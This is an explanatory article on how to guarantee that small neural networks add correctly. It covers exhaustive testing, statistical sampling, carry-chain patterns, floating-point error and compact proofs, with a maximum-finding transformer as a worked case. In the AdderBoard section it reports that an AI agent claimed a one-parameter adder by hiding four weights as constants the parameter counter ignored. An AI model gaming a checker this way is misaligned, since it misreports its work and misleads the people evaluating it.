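# Certifying that a neural network adds correctly: exhaustive testing, compact proofs and formal verification

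## What a guarantee of correct addition states

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the desired ones on a set of examples. Nobody writes a rule for addition into the network, so correct sums on the inputs tested don't guarantee correct sums on the rest. Addition is a good place to study this problem because a few lines of ordinary code give the right answer for every input, whereas no such code exists for recognising a cat.

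Exhaustive testing, also called brute force, runs the network on every input in question and counts the right answers. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to guarantee a count with less computation than exhaustive testing. Formal verification uses a solver, a program that either finds an input violating a stated property or proves that none exists. All three methods produce the same kind of statement, which has more parts than "the network adds correctly".

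### Three tasks called addition

The smallest task is addition modulo a prime number *p*, which means adding two numbers (the operands) and keeping the remainder after division by *p*. With *p* = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The input has the form "a b =", and each operand is a single token, the unit in which such a network reads and writes text. The number 112 is therefore one symbol without separate digits, so the network never has to carry. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and 113 possible answers, and the network produces its answer in a single step.

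Adding fixed-length numbers digit by digit is closer to what children learn. Here the tokens are digits and signs, and the network outputs the answer one digit at a time from the left. That order makes carrying difficult because the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the operands. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the leading 1 depends on the 5 and the 8 at the far right. The one-layer network of *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) computes each answer digit just one step before outputting it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that this network reaches 99% accuracy but fails when a carry must pass through several digits. For 555 + 446, it outputs 0901. The deeper networks in the 2024 paper handle most such cases. There are also far more possible questions. Two five-digit operands make 10¹⁰ questions, and each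 extra digit per operand multiplies that by 100.

A language model can also add, by completing a prompt such as "226+68=". It was trained on general text, and sums are a small part of what it learned. Its vocabulary includes words as well as numbers, so it could wrongly answer "the". Its mechanism may also differ. Quirke and colleagues, summarising another group's analysis of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe lookup tables combined with estimates of magnitude, whereas their own small networks follow a clean digit-by-digit algorithm. The prompts "226+68=" and "226 + 68 =" are different inputs, and the same question in words is another. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to decide which of these inputs it should cover.

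The domain of a guarantee is the declared set of inputs over which it holds. For addition modulo 113, the domain is fairly obvious, namely all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. For a language model, someone has to choose the domain, and a guarantee for sums written one way doesn't cover sums written any other way.

### Inside a small transformer

The transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and Nanda and colleagues used one small enough to describe step by step. An embedding, a table with one row per token, turns each of the three input tokens into a list of 128 numbers, and a second table adds information about position. Each of four attention heads then assigns the tokens so far positive weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to mix information from those tokens into the list at the "=" position. Attention is the only part that moves information between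 positions, so the network needs it to combine the two operands.

The mixed list then goes into a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final table, the unembedding, converts the result into 113 logits, one score per possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

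Some networks that add have no attention at all. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, study one with a single hidden layer, for a family of tasks that includes addition modulo *p*. Its whole computation fits on a line:

logit(c) = w(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU( lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b) )

Here *a* and *b* are the operands, *c* is a candidate answer, and the sum runs over the hidden units. The tables of numbers *w*, *u*, *l* and *r* are fixed and known once training stops, so "this network is right on at least 95% of pairs" is a mathematical statement that can in principle be proved or disproved.

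### Why the margin decides

The margin on a question is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. For example, in addition modulo 3, the possible answers are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct answer to 1 + 1 is 2. If the logits are 0.5 for answer 0, 1.5 for answer 1 and 4.0 for answer 2, the margin is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5. The network is right when the margin is positive, meaning that the correct answer has the highest logit. A negative margin means that a wrong answer has the highest logit, and a margin of zero means that the correct answer ties with at least one wrong answer.

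Suppose the numbers above belong to an idealised model, a simplified network that follows a proposed explanation exactly and is easy to analyse. We haven't run the real network on 1 + 1, but we have a proof that each of its logits lies within 1.0 of the idealised model's. In the worst case, the real network's correct logit is 3.0 and the rival is 2.5, so its answer must still be right. If the proof only shows that the logits lie within 1.5, the correct logit could be 2.5 and the rival 3.0. The real network may still be right, but a guarantee has to count this question as a possible failure.

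The error in the difference between two logits must therefore stay below the margin, and this error can be as large as the sum of the errors on each logit. Wu and colleagues build their guarantee on this argument. For every pair of operands, they compute a lower bound on the idealised model's margin and an upper bound on the distance to the real network. They count the pair as correct only if the margin bound is larger.

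A digit-by-digit answer has one margin for each output digit, and all of them must be positive. Checking each digit with the correct earlier digits in place is enough, because any wrong earlier digit makes the answer wrong.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, defines the margin slightly differently, measuring it from the class the network chose, as is usual for image classifiers. This suits robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the output, but a robust network can still give wrong answers. For addition, the correct answer is known for every input in the domain, so the margin can be measured from it directly.

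### The claim and its price

A guarantee of correct addition states that a given network's accuracy on a given domain is at least *b*. Accuracy is the fraction of the domain on which the output is correct, with every input counting equally. A bound of 99% on the 12,769 questions modulo 113 allows up to 127 wrong answers and need not identify them. If users often ask the questions the network gets wrong, they will see accuracy much lower than 99%.

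Solvers usually work with the all-or-nothing version. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives its standard form, in which the output must lie in one declared set whenever the input lies in another. For addition, the output set contains the outputs in which the correct answer has the highest logit. Proving this is the same as proving *b* = 100%.

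A certificate is a checked computation that guarantees a lower bound, *b*, on a particular network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into two parts. The first is a general proof, made once, that a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second is to run that calculation on one network's weights, which gives *b*.

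A method is sound if it never certifies more than is true. Wu and colleagues' calculation takes the weights and a proposed explanation of the mechanism, and its bound must hold even if the explanation is false, though a bad explanation can make the bound useless. A program that prints "accuracy is at least 0%" for every network is also sound, but its bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives no information about the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every property that is true. Compact proofs are generally not complete, as in the toy case with an error of 1.5, where the network may be right but gets no credit.

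A sound method is therefore judged by its tightness, meaning how close *b* comes to the true accuracy, and by how much computation it needs. Exhaustive testing is perfectly tight. For the one-line network above with *m* hidden units, each question takes about *m* × *p* multiplications and there are *p*² questions, so the total grows as *m* × *p*³. With 512 units and *p* = 113, that is roughly 740 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily. The growth rate matters more than this total. The weight tables hold only about 3 × *m* × *p* numbers, some 174,000 in this case, so reading the network once takes far less computation than running it on every question. Compact proofs try to use an amount of computation between these two, and are typically less tight as a result.

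Every method therefore has to answer four questions:

1. What does it claim? A lower bound on accuracy, correctness on every input, and an estimate with no guarantee behind it are different things.
2. Over which domain? Some results cover all pairs of operands, others a sample or a single way of writing the prompt.
3. At what computing cost, and how does the cost grow with larger numbers or a larger network?
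4. What must a reader trust? Somebody wrote the program that issued the certificate, and that program may contain mistakes.

In Murray's work, the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, has checked the theory, apart from some listed assumptions about matrix norms. Murray acknowledges that nobody has formally verified the separate Python program that issues the certificates.

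### Real numbers and floating point

The guarantee also requires trusting the computer's arithmetic. The formulas above describe a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Szász and colleagues show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add terms in a different order from one run to the next, so the same weights can produce slightly different logits on different machines or in repeated runs on the same machine.

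Rounding can break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The function x / (1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x grows over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues show that it can decrease in 32-bit floating point: it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a very slightly larger x. Verifiers have mostly analysed the real-number function, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that this can invalidate their guarantees. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

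Murray's tests on image classifiers give the most useful evidence of how much rounding error matters when certifying an ordinary network. He searched for pairs of nearby test-grade images that refute the certificates of a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. He found none on three ordinarily trained networks at the usual distances. He then altered a digit classifier by adding a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, and test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the running program classifies differently. Rounding errors were tiny in the ordinary networks and huge in the altered one, and a certifier that reasons about real numbers cannot detect that difference.

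In an addition network that nobody has tampered with, rounding probably doesn't change any answer that has a comfortable margin, but the proof was supposed to remove that uncertainty. The margin argument can be extended to cover rounding by proving a bound on how far rounding can move the logits and requiring the margin to exceed that bound also. Murray does this for plain layered networks, but his theory does not extend to a transformer's attention.

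Exhaustive testing covers the program that ran, on the machine and software where it ran. It needs no separate analysis of rounding because the test results already include its effects. It does not strictly cover the real-number function, or the same weights on other hardware, where different rounding could change the answer when two outputs are nearly tied. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs are about the real-number function, but they compute the certificate in floating point and leave the difference to future work. They explain that closing this gap would require a bound on the rounding error in the certificate's calculation and another on the rounding error in the network. Wu and colleagues also set floating-point error aside.

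Most solvers treat the network as a function on real numbers. Software verifiers instead reason about the actual code, including rounding, but they often fail to reach a correct verdict. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 small pieces of neural-network code and got correct verdicts on 11% of cases on average and wrong ones on 3%. A network that computes in small integers avoids the floating-point problem, but it is a different network from the one that somebody trained.

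## Testing every pair of operands, or a sample of them

Exhaustive testing is a proof in the ordinary mathematical sense. The claim that a network adds correctly modulo 113 consists of 12,769 smaller claims, one for each pair of operands, and running the network on a pair settles one of them. This requires no theory of how the network adds, so the method would work just as well on a stored table of answers or on a network whose weights no researcher has examined.

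The tester gets a complete list of wrong answers as well as the exact accuracy. Someone who knows which sums users ask most often can use that list to work out how often they will see an error.

For the guarantee to hold, the network must always give the same answer to the same question. Language models usually pick each token at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely, so the tester has to fix a deterministic rule, such as always picking the token with the highest logit. The guarantee then covers the model only when it runs under that rule.

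### How the number of questions grows

Two operands of *n* digits each make 10²ⁿ pairs. The table gives the time for a machine that answers a million questions a second.

| Operands | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 58 (addition modulo 59) | 3,481 | 0.003 seconds |
| 0 to 112 (addition modulo 113) | 12,769 | 0.013 seconds |
| up to three digits | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| up to five digits | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
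| up to ten digits | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |
| up to fifteen digits | 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ years |

For the smallest domains, there is no practical reason to use anything other than exhaustive testing. It takes so little compute there that it serves as a baseline for other methods, and Wu and colleagues compare the time their certificates take against it. Testing every pair of ten-digit operands would take a million machines working in parallel about three years.

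Five-digit addition is the borderline case for exhaustive testing. The networks that Quirke and colleagues trained have about 10 million weights and need roughly 20 million arithmetic operations per token. A five-digit question with its answer takes about 18 tokens, and the tester can check the whole answer in one pass by feeding in the correct earlier digits. Testing all 10¹⁰ questions therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 11 hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is feasible, but Quirke and colleagues instead tested each network on a million questions.

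For a language model, the number of cases to test is also multiplied by the number of ways to word the prompt. The appendix of *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) contains two different prompts that ask for a sum. One asks the model to calculate 684041602 + 386049129 and write the result after the word "ANSWER", and gives a worked example with 34 and 59. The other tells the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse the lists and pair the digits up, reporting each step under its own keyword.

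The worked example in the prompt could use any two two-digit numbers instead of 34 and 59, which makes 8,100 versions of the prompt. Testing each version on all million pairs of operands up to three digits would take 8.1 billion questions. Other text may also come before the sum. Ten preceding tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be chosen in about 10⁴⁷ ways, so no computer will ever test "226+68=" in every context in which a user might type it. A tester can, however, fix one template, with nothing before it, and run all million pairs. At a thousand answers a second this takes 17 minutes, and it proves whether the model adds these numbers correctly in that template.

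### What 10,000 correct answers establish

When the domain is too large to test in full, testers usually check a random sample. If the network is wrong on a fraction *f* of the domain, the chance that it correctly adds 10,000 pairs picked uniformly at random is (1 − *f*) to the power 10,000. This chance is about 5% for *f* = 0.03%, and smaller for any larger *f*. A tester who finds no failures in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. In general, *n* tests without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n* at the same confidence.

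This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so sampling takes little computation even when the domain is large, but it can leave many errors undetected. Among the 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit operands, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers. Lowering the limit to a single wrong pair would take 3 × 10²⁰ random tests, three times as many as testing every pair.

The 95% confidence level means that a network with a failure rate above 0.03% would fail such a test at least 95 times in 100. In the remaining cases it would pass, so a sampled test is not sound. The tester could demand 99.9% confidence, which raises the limit to about 0.07%, but some risk always remains.

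The calculation also assumes that the sample was not used to train or select the network. Suppose someone builds a thousand networks, each wrong on 0.05% of pairs, and tests them all on the same 10,000 pairs. About seven will get every pair right by luck. Anyone who sees only those seven and applies the 3/*n* rule to each will conclude that their failure rates are lower than they are.

The limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the sample. A counting program, discussed below with logic solvers, passed its sampled test but failed on other questions.

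### Carries that random tests almost never meet

Sums with a long chain of carries are an obvious place where rare failures could occur in addition. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, the units digits make 10 and send a carry to the left. Every other pair of digits sums to 9, so it passes the carry on, and the answer is 10,000,000,000. A network that loses the carry at any position gets the answer wrong.

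Such questions are rare among random ones. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 sum to 10 or more. Of the 100 possible pairs at any other position, 10 sum to exactly 9. A carry therefore runs through all ten digits with probability 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A random sample of 10,000 pairs has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of including even one such question. A network could get all 45 billion such questions wrong and still have an accuracy above 99.9999999%. The tester would need 6.7 billion random questions for a 95% chance of including one.

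Shorter chains are more common, but chains quickly become rarer as they get longer. Among 10,000 random pairs of ten-digit operands, about 31 contain a carry that must cross at least three digit pairs summing to 9, and about three contain one that must cross at least four. The chance that the sample contains any carry that must cross five or more is about one in five. So a network that loses every carry after four crossings will usually pass a random test of this size, though it is wrong on about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

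Choosing questions by carry pattern fixes this. Each position in a sum does one of three things: it sends nothing to the left, it starts a carry because its own digits add up to 10 or more, or it passes on a carry from the right. Only a position that receives a carry can pass one on, so ten-digit sums have 10,946 possible patterns. Testing one question per pattern is hardly more work than the random test, and it covers carries of every length in every position.

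*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) sorts six-digit additions into 89 cases. Counting the cases with no carry out of the top digit also gives 89.

Testing one question per pattern puts no statistical limit on the failure rate, since the network could answer that question correctly and get most of the others in the pattern wrong. If it correctly answered 10,000 random questions in each pattern, about 110 million in total, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was at most about 0.12% in every pattern at once. In the rarest pattern, where a carry crosses all ten digits, that rate would still allow around 55 million wrong answers.

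A more basic weakness is that the tester has to guess which questions are difficult for the network. Carrying is difficult for people and for many networks, but an early network from Quirke and colleagues made an error that had little to do with long chains of carries or borrows. When it subtracted a number from itself, it wrote minus zero instead of plus zero. Only about one six-digit question in a million has identical operands, and a tester who sorted questions by the length of the borrow would have had no reason to check those.

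### Networks trained on multi-digit addition

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Philip Quirke, Fazl Barez and colleagues studied a one-layer network trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions. It can't have memorised the rest, so it must calculate the answers. To test it, the researchers wrote more than 100 questions by hand and grouped them by the carrying they required. There is no carry in 888 + 11111. In 25 + 79, a carry passes through one pair of digits that sum to 9, and in 81818 + 18182 it passes through four such pairs.

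They also wrote a short program that implements the rule they believe the network follows. To find an answer digit, the rule adds the two digits above it, then adds 1 if the next pair to the right sums to 10 or more, or if that pair sums to exactly 9 and the pair to its right sums to 10 or more. The rule looks no further, so it misses any carry that has to cross two or more pairs that sum to 9.

If all six answer digits followed this rule, it would fail on exactly 1.35% of five-digit questions, which fits the 99% accuracy that Quirke and colleagues report. But for 555 + 446 the rule gives 0001, not the network's 0901. Looking only one position to the right gives 0901, but a network that always did so would be right on just 83% of five-digit questions, so neither version of the rule matches both the reported accuracy and the reported answer. The researchers also did not work out how the network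 computes the top two answer digits, which it learned faster than the others. The rule describes the network well, but a tester who relied on it would mispredict some of the network's wrong answers.

Quirke and colleagues describe an exact method for resolving carries from left to right, and argue that those of their deeper networks that add accurately use it. The method labels each digit pair "carry" if its sum is 10 or more, "no carry" if it is 8 or less, and "uncertain" if it is 9. An uncertain pair then takes the label of the pair to its right. For 555 + 448, the labels are uncertain, uncertain and carry, so both uncertain labels become carries and the answer starts with 1.

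Training on random questions would rarely show the network a long chain. Quirke and colleagues therefore altered 60% of the training questions to include more of the rare cases, for instance by changing digits of one operand so that several pairs summed to 9. They trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, with operands of 5 to 15 digits, and tested each on a million questions. Twenty-nine networks made fewer than ten errors, which they describe as 99.999% accuracy. These were 27 of the 39 networks trained on addition, alone or with subtraction, and two of the seven trained only on subtraction.

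These results are very good, but they come from samples. Nine errors in a million random questions are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of almost 16 in a million. At that rate, there would be 157,000 wrong answers for five-digit operands and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ for ten-digit operands. Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of the "deepest-cascade class" at about 3 in 10,000 for ten-digit questions. Carries through all ten digits are far rarer than that. The reported frequency is close to that of carries that cross at least four nines, so the class probably mixes chains of quite different lengths. A million uniformly random questions would contain about 300 from this class, but almost certainly none in which the carry runs the full length.

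### AdderBoard and the five-parameter adder

AdderBoard is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, began by giving the task to two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which produced networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, or weights. By April 2026, other people had reduced this to 62 parameters for a trained network and 10 for a network with weights set by hand.

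The rules are meant to ensure that the network does the adding. It must contain attention and produce its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input for the next. The code around it must not pair up digits or keep track of carries. Papailiopoulos's criterion is that the same code should work for a different task with different weights. Entrants may choose the input format, including the order of the digits, as long as the format is fixed and doesn't encode the answer.

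To qualify for AdderBoard, a network needs at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs of operands between 0 and 9,999,999,999. Paradigm, an investment firm, runs a similar contest for trained networks, and its *About the Addition Competition* sets the same pass mark. That mark is low for arithmetic, because a network with exactly 99% accuracy over all 10²⁰ possible pairs gets 10¹⁸ of them wrong. AdderBoard's list for April 2026 includes entries that scored 99.03% and 99.04%.

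AdderBoard's checking program also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains. These ten test long carries better than the 10,000 random questions do. The random questions are always the same because the program generates them from a published seed. Entrants can therefore run the official test as often as they like before submitting, so a model can get a perfect score because it was selected for passing those particular questions.

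In October 2026 a five-parameter network passed all 10,010 tests. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent designed it in eight minutes from the contest rules, setting the five weights by hand. He gives the previous record as ten parameters under strict counting, or six if a disputed entry is included. He also ran the official test with two other seeds and found no errors. Together, the 30,000 random pairs from the three runs lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.01%, so up to 10¹⁶ pairs could still be wrong. Accuracy fell to zero when random weights replaced the five chosen ones, so the result depends on the weights.

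The agent's next attempt shows a different problem with automatic tests. The agent reported a network with one parameter, but it had moved the other four weights into the program as constants, which the parameter counter ignored. The problem was how the checking program measured size, not the additions. Ganesan restored the count to five by treating such constants as weights.

Exhaustive testing is infeasible even for a network this small. Ganesan reports that 10,000 additions took about 30 seconds. At that speed, testing all 10²⁰ pairs would take about 9.5 billion years.

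### From 10²⁰ pairs to 200 cases

A person adding on paper needs to learn only 200 cases, not 10²⁰ sums. Each position has two digits and perhaps a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and each case determines one answer digit and whether to carry. Someone who handles all 200 correctly and always works from right to left will add numbers of any length correctly. The units position starts without a carry, so its answer digit and outgoing carry are right. The tens position then receives the right carry, and so on. Electronic circuits add binary numbers the same way, by chaining copies of a component called a full adder. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* compares its two-layer networks with that circuit.

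If a network provably worked like this, 200 tests would be enough instead of 10²⁰. Even if it treated every position differently, 200 tests for each of the ten positions plus two for the leading digit would be enough.

The five-parameter network looks well suited to such an argument. Ganesan explains that it reads the digits of both operands from the units upward and writes its answer in the same order. One attention head finds the average of the two digits at the current position, which the network doubles to get their sum. The other head works out the carry from the previous position by comparing the sum *s* of the two digits there with the answer digit *o* that the network wrote.

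If the previous digits were 7 and 8, with no carry coming in, then *s* = 15 and *o* = 5, so the difference *s* − *o* is 10. For 4 and 5 with a carry coming in, *s* = 9 and *o* = 0, so the difference is 9. When no carry is due, the difference is always 0 or −1. The second head calculates (*s* − *o*)/3, and a threshold halfway between the two groups of values turns this into a carry of 1 or 0. A long chain of nines is no harder than a short one here, because the network only ever has to pass the carry on by one position.

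The last step can be pictured as a circle with the ten digits spaced evenly around it, 36 degrees apart. The sum of the two current digits and the carry lands at a point on the circle, and each digit's logit is the cosine of its angle from that point. The correct digit is at angle zero, so its logit is 1. Its neighbours have a logit of 0.81, so the margin is 0.19 in all 200 cases.

The real network differs slightly from this idealised model. Attention weights are always positive, so the head that should average two digits also mixes in a little of every other digit it can see. Strictly speaking, each answer digit therefore depends on all the digits so far, and what matters is the size of that dependence.

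Ganesan gives the sharpness of the attention as 60 and says the position signal repeats every 11 tokens. If the attention scores are 60 times the cosine of the difference in position on that cycle, a digit one place away gets less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of a digit in the right place. All the misplaced digits together would then shift the calculated sum by less than 0.01, and the network outputs a wrong digit only if the shift exceeds 0.5. The margin for the carry threshold would be even larger.

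If those formulas match the actual program, this sketch could become a proof that the network is right on all 10²⁰ pairs, at least in exact arithmetic. Ganesan tested only sampled pairs. To complete the proof, someone would have to read the formulas from the code, bound every stray influence, and confirm that rounding error is smaller than the remaining margin. That would be a modest amount of work for a network with five parameters.

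Testing can't replace that step. A network could add perfectly except that it gets the units digit wrong whenever the first operand is 1,234,567,890. It would pass all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry if the tester embedded them in other numbers, and a sample of 10,000 random pairs has one chance in a million of including that operand. The 200 tests only cover the surrounding digits that the tester chose. Somebody has to examine the weights to show that the surrounding digits can never change the result.

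The same is true of less drastic savings, such as skipping 68 + 226 after testing 226 + 68. This would halve the work, but it is valid only if the network gives the same answer in both orders, which training doesn't guarantee. The design of the five-parameter network nearly guarantees it, because the first head averages the two digits and an average doesn't depend on their order.

For trained networks, the evidence of such independence is experimental. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* reports switching off attention in a one-layer network, one step at a time, and recording which answer digits went wrong. With attention off at the "=" sign, 47 questions went wrong only in the first digit, by far the most common result. Switching it off at each later step mainly affected one later digit. But the separation wasn't complete, since at the "=" sign seven questions went wrong only in the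 second digit and another seven only in the third.

Quirke and colleagues ran a stricter experiment on one of their accurate five-digit networks. They kept only the 48 of its 152 components that their explanation uses, and replaced the output of every other component with its average. The network retained 94% of its accuracy on addition. When they kept 48 random components instead, it retained none. The explanation therefore accounts for most of what the network does.

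The missing 6% is still too much for a proof that rests on 200 cases. The components outside the explanation evidently affect some answers, and a guarantee has to account for their effect on every pair, including untested ones. In the five-parameter network, a few lines of arithmetic might be enough, because its designer chose each weight for a stated purpose. A trained network comes with no such record, so someone first has to work out what its weights do, and then calculate from them how far the network can deviate from that explanation.

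## Compact proofs and their first test on a maximum-finding transformer

Gross and colleagues worked out what a trained network's weights do, then calculated how far the network could deviate from their explanation. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest rather than their sum, so 12, 40, 39, 5 should give 40. The researchers picked the simplest task they could because they wanted to know whether formal reasoning about a network can ever take less computation than brute force.

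The study is still the reference case for addition. Later certificates for networks that add modulo a prime use the same method. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, credits the original study with first mapping the trade-off between the computation a proof requires and the tightness of its bound.

### A general argument and one calculation

A compact proof consists of a general argument that holds for any weights and a complete record of the argument's calculation on one network. Gross and colleagues count only the record towards the proof's length, because a network's weights alone take up far more space than any reasonable argument. They measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and by how fast that number grows with the size of the network and its input. They measure tightness as certified accuracy divided by true accuracy.

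Brute force fits this scheme. Its general argument takes one line, because accuracy is defined as the share of right answers, but its run is very long.

To run faster, the calculation has to skip parts of the network that are unimportant according to the explanation, without invalidating the proof. Quirke and colleagues tested their explanation of a five-digit adder by replacing the components outside it with their average outputs. A proof must instead use whatever values would harm the network's performance most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

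A question counts as answered correctly only if the explained part puts the correct answer ahead by more than the unexplained part could offset.

Finding the most harmful values for every input would take as much work as brute force. The calculation therefore groups inputs and finds one worst case per group, which may combine values that never occur together in any input. Such combinations can only lower the bound, so the method stays sound.

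### How the network finds the largest number

The network is a transformer with a single attention head and no MLP, and it represents each token as a list of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. They trained each copy on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible ones. The average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

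With no MLP, the logits have a simple form. Leaving out some small effects of position, the logit of a candidate answer *c* is

logit(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ · V(tᵢ, c) + D(t₄, c)

The four input numbers are t₁ to t₄, and αᵢ is the share of attention that the number in position *i* receives. The table *V* holds what attending to a number adds to each answer's logit. The table *D* holds the contribution of the direct path, which bypasses attention and depends only on the final number because the network gives its answer at the last position.

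The researchers studied one network closely and then checked their findings on all 151. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24. Attention shares are proportional to the exponential of the score, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and average accuracy was 99.93% when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention.

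The table *V* then copies the attended number, so attending to 40 raises the logit of 40 above the other logits by about 22 on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences contain no number larger than 6.

In the sequence 12, 40, 39, 5, these figures give 40 about 77% of the attention and 39 almost all the rest. The lead of 40 over 39 is roughly (0.775 − 0.225) × 21.7, or 12. The entries of *D* have a typical size of 2.5, so the direct path is unlikely to matter. If the input is 40 and three copies of 39, the share of 40 drops to 53% and its lead to about 1.5. Sequences with several numbers just below the maximum are therefore difficult, and they account for most of the accuracy that the proofs fail to certify.

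### Pure sequences

Brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations on this task. The next proof takes about 2²⁵, four million times fewer, because it checks only "pure" sequences. These contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other number, which may appear more than once. For example, 10, 25, 40, 7 is mixed because it contains two other numbers, 10 and 25, besides the maximum 40 and the final 7. The related pure sequences are 10, 10, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. If the network gets these right in every order that keeps the 7 last, it must also get the mixed one right.

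The reason lies in how attention forms averages. Fix the largest number *m*, the final number and one wrong answer *c*. Let v(t) = V(t, c) − V(t, m), which is how strongly attending to *t* favours the wrong answer, and let w(t) be the exponential of its attention score. The attention head then contributes

S = Σ w(t) v(t) / Σ w(t)

summed over the four inputs. A higher *S* is worse. Rearranging gives Σ w(t) (v(t) − S) = 0, so if P(t) = w(t) (v(t) − S) is the pull of each number on the average, the pulls balance.

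Now suppose that two of the other inputs are different numbers, *x* and *y*. Replacing *y* with *x* changes the sum of the pulls by P(x) − P(y), and *S* rises if this is positive. Replacing *x* with *y* changes the sum by the opposite amount, so at least one of the two replacements doesn't lower *S*. A mixed sequence is therefore never worse than the worst pure sequence that such replacements can produce. Attention to position multiplies the two changes by different positive factors, which doesn't affect their signs.

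Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. The argument has to keep to attention weights close to those the network can actually produce. An average is highest when all the weight falls on its highest value, so a cruder version could put all the attention on the most misleading number. The network would then give no attention to the maximum and couldn't find it, so the certified accuracy would be 0%.

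The calculation covers about 179,000 cases, one for each combination of largest number, final number, other number and number of copies. In each case it assumes the least favourable order of the tokens. Suppose the maximum is 40, the final number is 7 and two of the first three positions hold smaller numbers, each from 0 to 39. If 38 of those 40 candidates pass the check, the calculation certifies every sequence whose two smaller numbers both come from the 38. That makes 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences out of 3 × 40² = 4,800, where the 3 counts the possible positions of the maximum.

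The certified accuracy averages 95.3% over the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. The true accuracy is 99.9%, so the networks get more than 4% of all sequences right without the proof certifying them. The example shows one way this happens. Two candidates fail, which leaves 468 sequences uncertified, although the network may well get most of them right.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker bounds

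Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size *v*, which is 64 here. A proof that needs less computation cannot check every combination of three numbers, so it has to treat the parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each.

The faster proofs reduce computation partly by simplifying the direct path. For each pair of final and largest numbers, the cubic proof adds the two numbers' contributions. The faster proofs find the most harmful contribution that any final number could make to each answer, then use it for every sequence. This works reasonably well because the entries of *D* are small.

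The attention pattern allows another simplification. Numbers well below the maximum receive very little attention, so the calculation can lump them together and assume the most misleading one. It does not count a sequence as correct if another number is too close to the maximum. If "too close" meant within four, this rule alone would limit the bound to about 77%, because only (60/64)⁴ of all sequences would qualify.

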